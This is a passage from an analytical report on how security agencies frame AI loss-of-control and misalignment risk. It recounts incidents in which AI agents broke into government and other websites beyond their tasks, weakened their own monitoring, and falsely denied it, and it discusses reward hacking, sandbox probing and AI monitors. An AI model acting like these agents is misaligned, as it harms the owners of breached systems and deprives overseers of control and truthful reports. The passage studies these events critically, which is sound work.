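The defence works less well for the sentence about AI-controlled networks. Europol was imagining a new kind of organisation there, and had no case or known offender to describe. Its method allows for this, because it ranks crime areas partly by how it expects them to develop, and its analysts consider innovation and new technologies as part of the wider environment. But once Europol predicted criminal networks controlled entirely by AI, it needed to say where their criminal purpose would come from.

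"Entirely AI-controlled" is an exaggeration if a person supplies the AI's purpose and can withdraw it. If nobody does, misalignment is the obvious explanation for its criminal purpose, and Europol itself has made misalignment relevant to the report. Someone might also deliberately build a criminal AI and then give up control of it, but the report should have mentioned that possibility too. The omission is small, since it concerns one sentence in a report of nearly a hundred pages, and deleting the word "entirely" would have mostly fixed it.

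The defence is stronger for the 2026 passage, because Europol says explicitly that offenders are using the agents. But in the same passage, Europol expects offenders to become so distant from their crimes that investigators may find only the agent. A misaligned agent would leave much the same evidence: a break-in, stolen passwords and no sign of an offender. An investigator who expects a well-hidden offender could easily take this as proof of the offender's skill and keep looking.

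De Bolle had described a simpler version of this problem in 2025. According to Agence Europe, she said that police might no longer know whether a person or an AI had produced a piece of content. With agents, police may know that an AI did something but still need to find out whether anyone told it to. The best evidence would often be the user's instructions and the agent's logs. Europol wants easier access to data held by online services so that it can identify criminals, but the same records could sometimes show that no criminal was involved. They could also show that someone had been careless, which may matter to a court even if nobody intended the break-in.

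Csernatoni and Pawlak recommend that the EU develop a strategy for monitoring autonomous agents in real time and invest in AI defences. Such monitoring might also help, because a record of an agent's actions is useful whether or not the agent is following orders. But to tell whether the agent is misaligned, investigators also need to know what its orders were.

In June 2026, Europol published *The blueprint of criminal opportunism*, a new report on the EU's most threatening criminal networks, which Euronews covered on 26 June in *New Europol report delves into EU's most threatening criminal networks* (2026). Europol says in its online summary that the networks have kept "a consistent threat profile" over the previous two years, while cybercrime has become more prominent. It also says that criminals use AI, encrypted messages and digital platforms "to scale operations while minimising risk".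 The summary does not mention agents or AI-controlled networks, but it is only a few sentences long, so the full report may well discuss them.

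## MI5's 2025 warning about AI that escapes human control

In its 2025 forecast of AI-controlled criminal networks, Europol did not specify where the networks' criminal purpose would come from. Seven months later, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned that AI systems might cause harm without meaning to.

### One last risk

Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, gives a speech every year on threats to Britain. *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), which he delivered on 16 October, is mostly about terrorists and about Russia, Iran and China. He said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020, and that in the past year MI5 had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal plots backed by Iran. The number of people MI5 was investigating for involvement in state threats had risen by 35 per cent.

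Near the end he turned to AI, which he called "one last risk I can't ignore", and began with misuse. He said that would-be terrorists try to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, and that states use it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber attacks. These are the kinds of misuse that Europol reports describe. He then described how MI5 uses AI itself, for instance to find the one picture with a gun in it, or the phrase in suspects' messages that reveals an assassination plot.

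He then turned to AI systems with no human adversary behind them. MI5 had spent more than a century outwitting "human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries", he said, and now also had to consider "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He called these potential future risks.

McCallum seemed worried about sounding foolish. He mentioned the danger of hype, said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and described himself as on the whole a tech optimist. But he said that AI was improving quickly, and that people would expect MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the UK AI Security Institute to be thinking about what defending the country might involve in future. He said AI might never "mean" us harm, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

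The disclaimer had limited success. A Reuters story that NewsX (2025) carried reported it and went straight on to the *Terminator* films.

LBC (2025), a British radio station, reported that spies "have begun work on tackling" the risk from rogue AI, but McCallum said only that one would expect the three organisations to be "thinking deeply" about it, and that "we're on the case". He named no team, budget or project for this work, though in the same speech he did announce a new centre for dealing with vulnerable young people drawn to extremism.

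### A danger without a motive

MI5 normally decides whether something is its responsibility by asking who did it and why. Earlier in the speech, McCallum said it can be hard to tell whether a violent crime was the work of a terrorist or a foreign state, which would make it a national security matter, or of someone with a private grievance. He counted AI systems that escape human control as a future task for MI5 even though such a system is neither a terrorist nor a spy and may have no hostile motive.

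The public warning about loss of control from MI5's director general suggests that security services can recognise a danger even when there is no enemy behind it. MI5 has more reason than most agencies to think in terms of hostile people, since finding them is nearly all it does. The habit of looking for enemies therefore does not, alone, explain why other agencies have left loss of control out of their forecasts.

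However, he named loss of control but not misalignment. He did not say why an AI system would evade oversight, and someone could build one to do so deliberately. His remark that AI may never "mean" us harm suggests that he was thinking mostly of systems that nobody built to evade oversight, and misalignment is the usual explanation for why such systems would do it. But he did not explain how a system might come to pursue the wrong goal.

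A speech is also weaker evidence than a threat assessment. McCallum did not rank the risk against the others or say how likely it was, and he spent only about 130 of more than 2,000 words on autonomous systems. On Entman's account of framing, this is not very salient. But a spy chief's annual speech reaches many people who would never read a hundred-page report, including some members of Parliament.

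### The question in the House of Lords

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted McCallum's warning in a question asking the government what it was doing to ensure that the development of advanced AI "remains safe and controllable". The Lords scheduled a short debate on the question for 8 January 2026, and the House of Lords Library wrote a briefing for it.

The librarians describe the causes McCallum left out. They distinguish passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI properly, from active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine that supervision. People might stop supervising because the decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, because they trust the machine too much, or because their competitors have already automated the same work. McCallum's word "evade" fits the active kind better. But the passive kind could happen at MI5 itself if officers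 relied on the software that looks for guns and stopped checking the pictures it didn't flag.

Misalignment is one cause they give for active loss of control. Their example is an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents at an imaginary company harmless business goals and put them under pressure. Some of the models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. If this happened at a real defence company, MI5 would naturally look for a spy first.

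The librarians also reported that experts did not think current systems could undermine human control. The AI Security Institute had written in December 2025 that some of the abilities a model would need to do so were improving.

The government had set out much of its position before the debate. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, said in a written answer that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". This is a cautious answer, because it does not make clear how seriously he takes it himself.

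Ministers agreed that the risk of AI escaping human control deserved attention, but Britain had no law specifically on AI to make developers address it. Regulators applied existing laws to whatever an AI system was being used for. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a committee of MPs that she was thinking about specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill".

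The British government had distinguished misuse from loss of control before McCallum's speech in October, which was new mainly because the warning came from the head of a security agency. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain and other governments signed a declaration that named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" alongside intentional misuse. The British government also commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study how to prepare for loss of control emergencies. In July 2025, three months before the speech, RAND published its findings. It recommended that governments and developers first agree on what loss of control is and how to detect it, then on who raises the alarm and how to contain the system.

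### From safety to security

The AI Security Institute, which McCallum mentioned alongside MI5 and GCHQ, began as the AI Safety Institute. The government launched it at the Bletchley Park summit to test advanced AI systems, and renamed it in February 2025 to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications".

The institute continued to work on loss of control after replacing "safety" with "security" in its name, even though "security" usually suggests protection from somebody. Less than a month after the name change, it published a description of its work on reducing risks. The House of Lords Library draws on that description to explain what two teams do about loss of control.

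The control team designs and tests ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control. In one arrangement, an AI monitor watches another AI system and flags anything suspicious for a person to review. For example, if an AI agent in an office messaged a colleague to request her password, the monitor could hold the message until someone had read it. This can work even if the agent is misaligned, as long as the monitor detects the suspicious behavior.

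The alignment team tries to make such measures less necessary. It funds research into methods that reward AI systems for behaving as people want. It is looking for methods that need little or no human supervision, because people cannot check everything that a large number of capable systems do. Adding more human judges would not necessarily help, because a system can learn to persuade them, as in Bengio and colleagues' example. But if an automated method replaces the judges, somebody still has to check whether the method is right.

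This is fairly good evidence that the British services can delegate misalignment to another public body that has the subject in its remit and staff working on it. It also makes it easier to excuse the NCSC for leaving misalignment out of its May 2025 forecast. The arrangement's weak point is that the institute had no basis in law in 2025. The government said in January that it intended to provide one, but by the end of the year it had not published the AI legislation it had promised.

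### "An actor which is smarter than we are"

British intelligence chiefs spoke about AI again several times in 2026. In May Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, called AI "an unstoppable force" in a lecture at Bletchley Park, according to AM 920 The Answer's *UK cyberspying chief calls AI 'an unstoppable force' and warns about Russia* (2026). She may have meant only that nobody can halt the technology's progress, not that people would be unable to switch off a particular system.

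McCallum gave his next annual speech on 13 October, after a summer in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into other people's systems. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that human history had given us "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are".

The word "actor" is notable coming from a security official because it treats AI itself as a threat actor. An agency that organises its reports by type of attacker currently has no place for misaligned agents, but it could cover them by adding a chapter on AI systems, without changing anything else.

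The word "actor" could also mislead. An actor who out-thinks us sounds like an enemy with a plan, but McCallum had taken care to say in 2025 that AI may never mean us harm. An agent could steal a password just to finish a report, with no hostility towards anyone. The word also makes it easy to forget the company that built the agent. Tucker and colleagues made the same complaint about the UN panel's account.

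McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, its third such centre, after those for terrorism and state threats. Its staff include experts from the AI Security Institute, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, and its task is to "separate the bluster from the realities". He said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", so that departments do not work from competing views. This is much more than he offered a year earlier. If the centre takes up loss of control, the institute's experts will know the subject, but their colleagues usually deal with criminals and hackers.

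Much of what he said about AI in 2026 concerned misuse. He said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) describes the intelligence agencies' work with the AI Security Institute as an effort to stay ahead of people who want to misuse AI.

McCallum worried most about AI being misused for bioweapons, which Constantin notes has not happened yet. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the *Guardian* that AI amplifies existing expertise, so the more immediate concern is states and well-funded groups. MI5 is evidently willing to emphasize a danger before there are any cases of it. Thin evidence would therefore be a weak reason to give loss of control less attention, especially after the OpenAI incidents.

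News outlets differed on whether AI was a threat itself or something that made other threats worse. Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) lists AI as a threat alongside states and terrorists. Egypt Independent's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), a CNN story, opens with threats from states and terrorists that AI could supercharge. The Czech site Novinky presented AI in both ways. The headline of *Poprvé čelíme aktérovi chytřejšímu než my, řekl šéf MI5* (Novinky, 2026) means "For the first time we face an actor smarter than us", which is firmer than what McCallum said, but the summary below it is about AI helping hostile actors to develop biological weapons.

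At least one specialist also understood the warning to be about misuse. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), the counterterrorism expert Farah Pandith praises McCallum for recognising the threat from AI, which she describes as the power of AI "in the hands of bad actors". Her example is a video news anchor that Islamic State supporters generated with AI. She thinks McCallum said too little about the algorithms that choose what teenagers see on social media and can draw them towards extremism. An algorithm may recommend extremists' videos without anyone at the company wanting it to, so her complaint is partly about harm that no bad actor intended.

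### Agents that never stop, and a speech in Doha

Some security specialists outside government have examined loss of control in more depth. CNAS, an American national security think tank, published a report on "sovereign agents", which Euronews covered on 4 November in *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026). CNAS argues that the next big risk comes more from agents that never stop than from agents that go rogue on a task.

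Such an agent need not be misaligned, and better training would not help much if it is only following instructions. A proposal from the Centre for AI Safety, included in the House of Lords Library's briefing, fits this case better. It would make cloud computing companies liable for AI systems that have escaped human control and run on their hardware, which would give the companies a reason to find such systems and shut them down.

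On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI at a conference in Qatar, according to SecurityWeek's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026). Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* reports that she said AI could threaten human control, as well as critical infrastructure and encryption. *MI6 Chief Warns Humanity Could Lose Control of Artificial Intelligence* (The Intellectualist, 2026), a newsletter article that relies on Sky News reporting, adds that she was concerned about chemical and biological weapons.

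MI5 and MI6 have both warned in public about losing control of AI. These British services can get advice from the AI Security Institute, and their government has discussed the subject since 2023, so their statements are poor evidence of what French or German intelligence officers think.

Metreweli urged developers to open their laboratories and technologies to testing, and to keep people involved in all key decisions. Neither measure depends on catching a human culprit, and both would be useful against a misaligned system. She also called for crisis hotlines with China. These could matter as much if an AI agent broke into a foreign power grid without orders as they would in a confrontation with a hostile state. The government whose grid was breached would probably suspect an attack, and the other side would need a way to explain that it was unintended.

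## How officials explained the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, although its task was only to research medical spending. The break-in was one of several incidents that year in which agents attacked or took over other people's websites, apparently without anyone telling them to. Juhan Lepassaar, the director of ENISA, said the agents were exploiting freedom people had given them, and that it was inaccurate to speak of AI escaping human control.

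### The Medicare portal

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the break-in from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in parliament in November. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal where Services Australia publishes Medicare statistics.

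There it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file that it then read back. An intruder might create such a file to find out whether they can change things on the server as well as read them, but it has no obvious use for someone who only wants spending figures.

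OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the break-in, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. It offered a briefing and wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, deleted data or kept its access.

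Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until a routine check of the inbox almost 36 hours later. Staff then spent several days confirming the vulnerability. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The form of the notice may have contributed to the delay. The email included the essential fact that a model had got into the server, but it resembled a bug report, so staff checked whether the bug was real. The prime minister might well have heard sooner if someone had phoned to report a break-in.

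Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, announced the breach in late September while at the United Nations in New York. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said the agent had accessed public and non-public files but, as far as anyone then knew, no personal information. He also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government. ASD, the country's signals intelligence agency, was helping find out which other systems the agent had affected. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might be compromised.

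### A dormant wiki and a false denial

OpenAI had been slow to disclose an earlier incident as well. In spring 2026, a large group of its agents took over DSEwiki, a little-used website for German software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it.

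OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was working on such matters with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide". The article mistakes the site for the German Wikipedia.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened, because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's investigators concluded that the agents had been trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations, and also found evidence that training may have played a part.

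Sometimes it is unclear whose agents were involved. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) describes unsuccessful attempts to hack government websites in both countries. The evidence points to agents from Google and OpenAI that were collecting datasets, but the researchers who examined the attempts could not confidently say who was responsible.

In October OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine coding work inside the company had weakened the system that monitored them, and that one of them later denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not count these cases among its most severe. They damaged no systems outside OpenAI, but they are harder to explain than the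 Medicare breach.

### Lepassaar's explanation

Lepassaar gave his view of such incidents to ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster. Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026) summarised the interview in English on 1 October. A week earlier, AI researchers and company executives had warned at the United Nations that AI could escape human control and seriously threaten humanity. Lepassaar replied that this did not accurately describe how agents work.

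In his account, an agent is a program that uses a language model in repeated cycles to plan, analyse the results and adjust its actions until it reaches a goal. It is not conscious, and it does not act independently, since people set its goal and limits. Problems arise when people give the agent too much freedom, fail to consider what it can do, or make mistakes in its design. The loopholes agents exploit are instructions that people made too flexible.

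He also said that criminals increasingly use AI models to find weaknesses in software. The models were very effective at finding them and fairly good at exploiting them, he said, while repairs take longer and need more human work. This was also ENISA's main concern in its July paper on frontier AI.

Another Estonian security specialist had been much harsher a few days earlier. In ERR's *Dan Bogdanov* (2026), Bogdanov, who directs the information security institute at Cybernetica, calls stories about AI that breaks into servers by itself a smokescreen for more mundane cyber and economic risks. According to the headline, such talk serves stock market interests. AI companies can benefit when people think their products are frighteningly capable, but OpenAI did not act as if it wanted the publicity. It kept quiet about the wiki until Reuters found out, and Australia heard about Medicare from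 an email to a public inbox.

### What tighter limits would have prevented

Lepassaar correctly describes how the technology works, and much of the Medicare case supports him. OpenAI ran an agent without its usual safeguards, let it reach other people's websites and took weeks to notice what it had done. If the agent had been able to download only published files, it would have had far fewer ways to break in, whatever it was inclined to do.

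The best evidence for his view comes from OpenAI's own tests after the Hugging Face incident. According to CyberScoop, the company found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" when they run with ChatGPT's production harness (the software that gives a model tools and restricts their use) and system prompt (its standing instructions). The software and instructions around a model therefore greatly affect its behavior. But OpenAI's wording, "can drop", suggests that the reduction was not always so large, and the remaining risk depends on how often the models misbehaved without that harness and prompt.

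OpenAI also decided to restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects and alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. If nobody resolves a problem, the work stops automatically. These are the sort of limits Lepassaar meant.

He is also right to include people's decisions in his explanation, as Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN panel to do. Someone at OpenAI decided to remove the safeguards, and someone decided how closely to monitor the agent.

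"Escape" is also a poor word for the Medicare breach, because nothing in the published timeline suggests that OpenAI tried to stop the agent and failed. Its staff were not watching the agent closely enough, which is closer to what the House of Lords Library calls passive loss of control.

### What they leave unexplained

His explanation, loose instructions and missing safeguards, accounts for why the agent was able to break in, but not for why it treated a break-in as part of the job. A junior analyst asked by a ministry to research medical spending would look up the published figures and, if she needed more, write to the agency that holds them. Her instructions would be just as flexible as the agent's, but nobody would have to tell her not to hack the agency's server.

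Part of the explanation has to be the model and how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI itself named several patterns of misalignment behind the Hugging Face incident, including reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend) and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. Lepassaar could count this among the design mistakes, since people did the training. But developers reward certain results without specifying each habit the model should learn, and they find out later what it has learned.

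So "people set the goal" is true of an agent's task, but only partly true of the tendencies it already has when it starts. If Lepassaar's "design mistakes" include faults in training, his explanation allows for misalignment without using the word, and he disagrees less with the people at the United Nations than it seemed. If he means only settings and permissions, he has left out a cause that OpenAI found in its own models.

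This affects what companies should do. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident lists alignment as a separate part of the company's plan, alongside containment, monitoring and incident response. Tighter permissions limit the damage from misaligned behavior but don't correct the misalignment. An agent also needs some freedom to be useful, and a company that later gives it more will still have the same problem.

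The false denial in October is the hardest case for Lepassaar. An operator can stop an agent from changing the monitoring system, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend similar protection for the logs of an agent's actions. But an agent needs no special permission to answer a question falsely, and no setting lets it report on its work while preventing false reports. Operators also rely partly on these reports to decide how much freedom to give an agent, so a false one undermines the judgement he wants people to exercise.

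### Persistence without a hidden goal

Lepassaar could fairly reply that the agents were only trying too hard. OpenAI suggested that the October behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, though ABC News reports that the company had no explanation it found satisfying. Zorz (2026) also writes in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the reason is still unknown.

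An earlier case gives the idea some support. OpenAI had an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the persistence that helps such models solve hard problems also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI had trained the model not to give up, and the model applied this to the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in.

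OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from its failures. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the model to remember them better made it follow them for longer. An agent that switches off a monitor may therefore have forgotten the instruction not to, or may have treated the monitor as another obstacle.

The agent's denial might have been a malfunction. A language model that invents facts can presumably also invent an account of its own work. An agent that had lost track of a long session might deny changing the monitoring because that was the most plausible answer. Alternatively, training may have rewarded reports that sounded good, or the agent may have been concealing what it had done.

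These explanations lead to different predictions. An over-persistent agent should interfere with monitoring mainly when the monitoring gets in the way of its task, and should stop if someone offers it a permitted way to finish. An agent that has learned to avoid oversight would also interfere when doing so didn't help it complete the task. Developers can test these explanations by repeating the experiment with different tasks and obstacles.

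Investigators can also read the agent's reasoning traces, the notes that many models write while working through a problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes a way to investigate such incidents, mentions an OpenAI agent whose trace showed that it planned to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. A trace may be incomplete or misleading, but it is much more useful to an investigator than the agent's denial alone.

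Over-persistence seems the most likely explanation for the Medicare breach. The agent was looking for medical data, met an obstacle at one agency and tried another. It is less clear that over-persistence explains the denial, which did not obviously help with the coding. But over-persistence of this kind is still misalignment, and the server was breached even though the agent was only trying to finish some research. Misalignment does not require a hidden goal or consciousness, so Lepassaar's remark that agents are not conscious does not count against this explanation.

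### The breach on a threat report form

Most threat reports describe an incident by who did it, why, how, through which weakness and to whom. Some of these categories fit the Medicare breach well.

| Field | Likely entry | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI, its agent, or "unknown" | Poorly: each entry misleads |
| Motive | Espionage, or none | Poorly: the task was ordinary research |
| Method | Commands sent through a public page, without a password | Well |
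| Vulnerability | A flaw in the portal | Partly: leaves out the failures at OpenAI |
| Victim | Services Australia | Well |

Entering "OpenAI" in the first field would suggest that the company had decided to hack a foreign government. "An AI agent" would be accurate but would omit the company that could have stopped the agent. An analyst who did not know about the agent would have to write "unknown", and most readers would then imagine a careful human hacker. The attempts on the American and Canadian websites are still roughly at this stage. ENISA's 2020 catalogue would not have helped, since it lists only human threat actors.

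The motive is even harder to record. Before September, an Australian investigator who found traces of the break-in would have seen that someone had tried to break into one health agency, failed, and then taken non-public files from another. The investigator could reasonably have guessed that this was espionage or a criminal looking for data to sell. Leaving the motive field empty would be more honest, but it would suggest that nobody had discovered the motive yet. The purpose was clear, to complete the research task, but that does not explain why anyone would commit a crime for it.

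The fields for method and victim need little change. Services Australia could repair its server with the same information whether a spy, a teenager or an AI agent had broken in. This is a strength of the usual form, because network defenders put repair first.

The vulnerability field covers only part of the problem. The portal had a flaw, but so did the arrangements at OpenAI, where an agent without the usual safeguards had access to the internet and nobody noticed for weeks. A form that records only the victim's weaknesses would lead to advice for Services Australia on checking its web pages, but none for OpenAI.

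The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that records AI incidents without starting from an attacker. One entry, OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), identifies the AI system, describes the malfunction, and then finds that it caused no harm under the monitor's definition. This approach would suit the Medicare breach better, although "malfunction" does not quite fit an agent that got the data it was looking for.

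*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also covers the tools an agent could use. One of its examples is an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and changed the system until the machine stopped working. A threat report could cover such cases by adding a few fields for the agent's instructions, its tools and permissions, and the people who were supposed to be watching it. With those filled in, the Medicare breach would be easier to understand. The empty motive field would also matter less, because a reader could see that the agent had exceeded an ordinary instruction.

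### From Canberra to Brussels

Albanese said that an agent had "infiltrated" a government website, a word people normally use for spies, but he complained to Altman. He named the agent as the intruder and held the company responsible for telling the government. ASD had already used the term "goal misalignment" for the gym booking in August, so at least one national security agency had words for an agent that exceeds its instructions. In the Medicare case, ASD's first job was to find out how far the intruder had got, as it would be in any break-in.

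In Britain, McCallum described AI as an "actor", which is almost the opposite of Lepassaar's view that an agent only uses the freedom people give it. Both descriptions could fit the same agent, since McCallum's is about what it can do and Lepassaar's is about who let it do so.

EU officials did not agree on what to emphasize either. On 25 August Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology and security, warned of AI slipping out of human control, according to The Express Tribune's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026). A fuller story from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *AB, yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkmasını ciddi güvenlik riski görüyor*, reports that she called this the most serious security threat from AI. Five weeks later, the head of the EU's cybersecurity agency said that talk of AI escaping misdescribed the technology.

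In between, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned that advanced AI could unleash hacking on an unprecedented scale (Townsend, 2026, *EU Chief Warns of AI-Powered Hacking, Moves to Rein In Social Media*). Such hacking could come from criminals with better tools or from agents that nobody had told to attack, and governments would have to prepare differently for each.

Virkkunen and Lepassaar differ more in the terms they use than in the remedies they propose. She wanted safeguards always in force and people in control, which is very similar to his advice not to give agents too much freedom. The EU says its AI Act, with its fines and possible bans, is strong enough to make companies reduce such risks, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

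But Virkkunen also asked for models to be evaluated continuously and monitored after they reach the market. Monitoring after release would not have caught the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because it was internal to OpenAI. Somebody would have had to monitor it during training and testing.

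## Why agencies look for a malicious actor

Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission and Juhan Lepassaar of ENISA spoke about losing control of AI in very different terms, so officials evidently have some choice in how they describe the risk. But in their threat reports, Europol and ENISA nearly always attribute the danger to criminals or hostile states.

There are at least five plausible explanations. Several could be true at once, but they predict different things.

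| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Agencies that the law ties to crime leave out harm without an offender, and agencies with a broader mandate include it |
| Data | Coverage follows past investigations, so a danger without suspects stays out even if analysts have heard of it |
| Institutional interest | Agencies emphasise threats that support their requests for powers and money |
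| Security firms | Reports that rely on these firms emphasise the attacks that the firms detect and sell protection against |
| Reasoned judgement | Agencies say that misalignment is speculative or belongs to another body, and cover it more as evidence grows |

### Crimes, threats and incidents in EU law

Under its founding regulation of 2016, Europol helps member states prevent and combat terrorism, serious crime that affects at least two of them, and crimes that harm a common interest covered by EU policy. Its officers have no direct enforcement powers. They gather and share information, and in the field they support national authorities, who stay in charge. If nobody has committed a crime, they usually have no investigation to support.

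ENISA works under the EU's Cybersecurity Act (Regulation (EU) 2019/881), which defines a cyber threat as "any potential circumstance, event or action" that could harm networks and information systems, their users or other people. This definition doesn't require a malicious actor, so it covers a flood in a server room or an AI agent that deletes the wrong files.

NIS2, a 2022 directive on the security of important services and companies, adopts this definition, according to Springlex's *Article 6 Definitions*, an unofficial copy of the text. *Incident*, from the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces the directive's definition of an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of the services that information systems provide. Neither definition mentions an attacker.

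In the recitals of NIS2, which explain the law's purpose but impose no duties by themselves, legislators call for an "all-hazards approach", in which companies protect their systems against failures, human error and natural phenomena as well as malicious acts. A company that suffers a significant incident should send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the notification. The early warning should say, where applicable, whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act, but a company has to report serious accidents too.

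Suppose an AI agent broke into a European health service's server, as OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. This would be an incident under NIS2, because the agent had compromised the confidentiality of the files it read. If the damage was enough to count as significant, the health service would have to report the break-in whether or not it suspected malice. It probably would report suspected malice, since it would not know about the agent. It would have a reason to call the police only if it suspected a serious crime.

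If mandates explain what agencies cover, ENISA should cover accidents and Europol mostly should not. ENISA's 2020 catalogue fits this well, as it includes many accidents. But ENISA organised the main chapters of its 2025 and 2026 threat reports by type of attacker, even though the legal definition of a cyber threat had not changed since 2020. The law can therefore help explain why ENISA differs from Europol, but not why ENISA's own publications differ.

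A narrow mandate also doesn't stop an agency from mentioning a danger that it leaves to others. France's ANSSI told readers which subjects its guide on generative AI excluded. Without exceeding its powers, Europol could have added a sentence to its 2026 assessment of internet crime saying that an AI agent may break into a system without an offender behind it. MI5, which spends nearly all its time on hostile people, gave a similar warning in 2025.

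### What a police dataset can contain

According to an appendix to Europol's 2026 assessment, the "core dataset" is criminal intelligence from operations that Europol's cybercrime centre supported. Member states and other partners supply this intelligence, which relates to major investigations from 2025. Analysts add the knowledge of Europol's own specialists, internal and external reports, and open sources. They then assess the threat with indicators on criminal actors and networks, criminal processes, infrastructure, financial transactions and the impact on society.

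A break-in by a misaligned agent would enter this dataset only after several steps. Someone has to notice it and tell the police, which NIS2 encourages only when the victim suspects a serious crime. The police have to open a case and share it with Europol, and the case has to become part of an investigation that Europol supports. If detectives trace the break-in to a developer's test and conclude that nobody intended it, they will probably close the case or pass it to a regulator. An analyst who received the case anyway could describe the infrastructure and the impact, but would have no criminal actor to enter and probably no payments.

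If the detectives cannot trace the break-in, the case may stay open against an unknown offender, and Europol's data could then include it as an unsolved hack. A harm that has no offender therefore cannot be recorded correctly, though it might be recorded as a crime by someone the police have yet to find.

Europol recognises that the crime it knows about depends on where police are looking. It calls the Philippines a hotspot for live-streamed child abuse, and thinks this is partly because people there speak English and have fast internet. But it also attributes the finding to the country's established cooperation with investigators and greater efforts against such abuse. Many victims are probably in other regions, where the crime remains "under-detected".

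Europol makes a similar caveat about ransomware. Closed groups write their own malware, run much of their own infrastructure and buy few services from other criminals. Europol says this makes them harder to identify, because they are less likely to appear in seized or leaked data. An agent that goes wrong inside an AI company is even less likely to appear in data from the servers that police seize.

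This kind of data can also reinforce old priorities. Every four years, a Europol assessment helps EU ministers choose targets for joint investigations, which then produce intelligence for the next assessment. If a crime is missing from one assessment, police have less reason to collect the information that would put it in the next.

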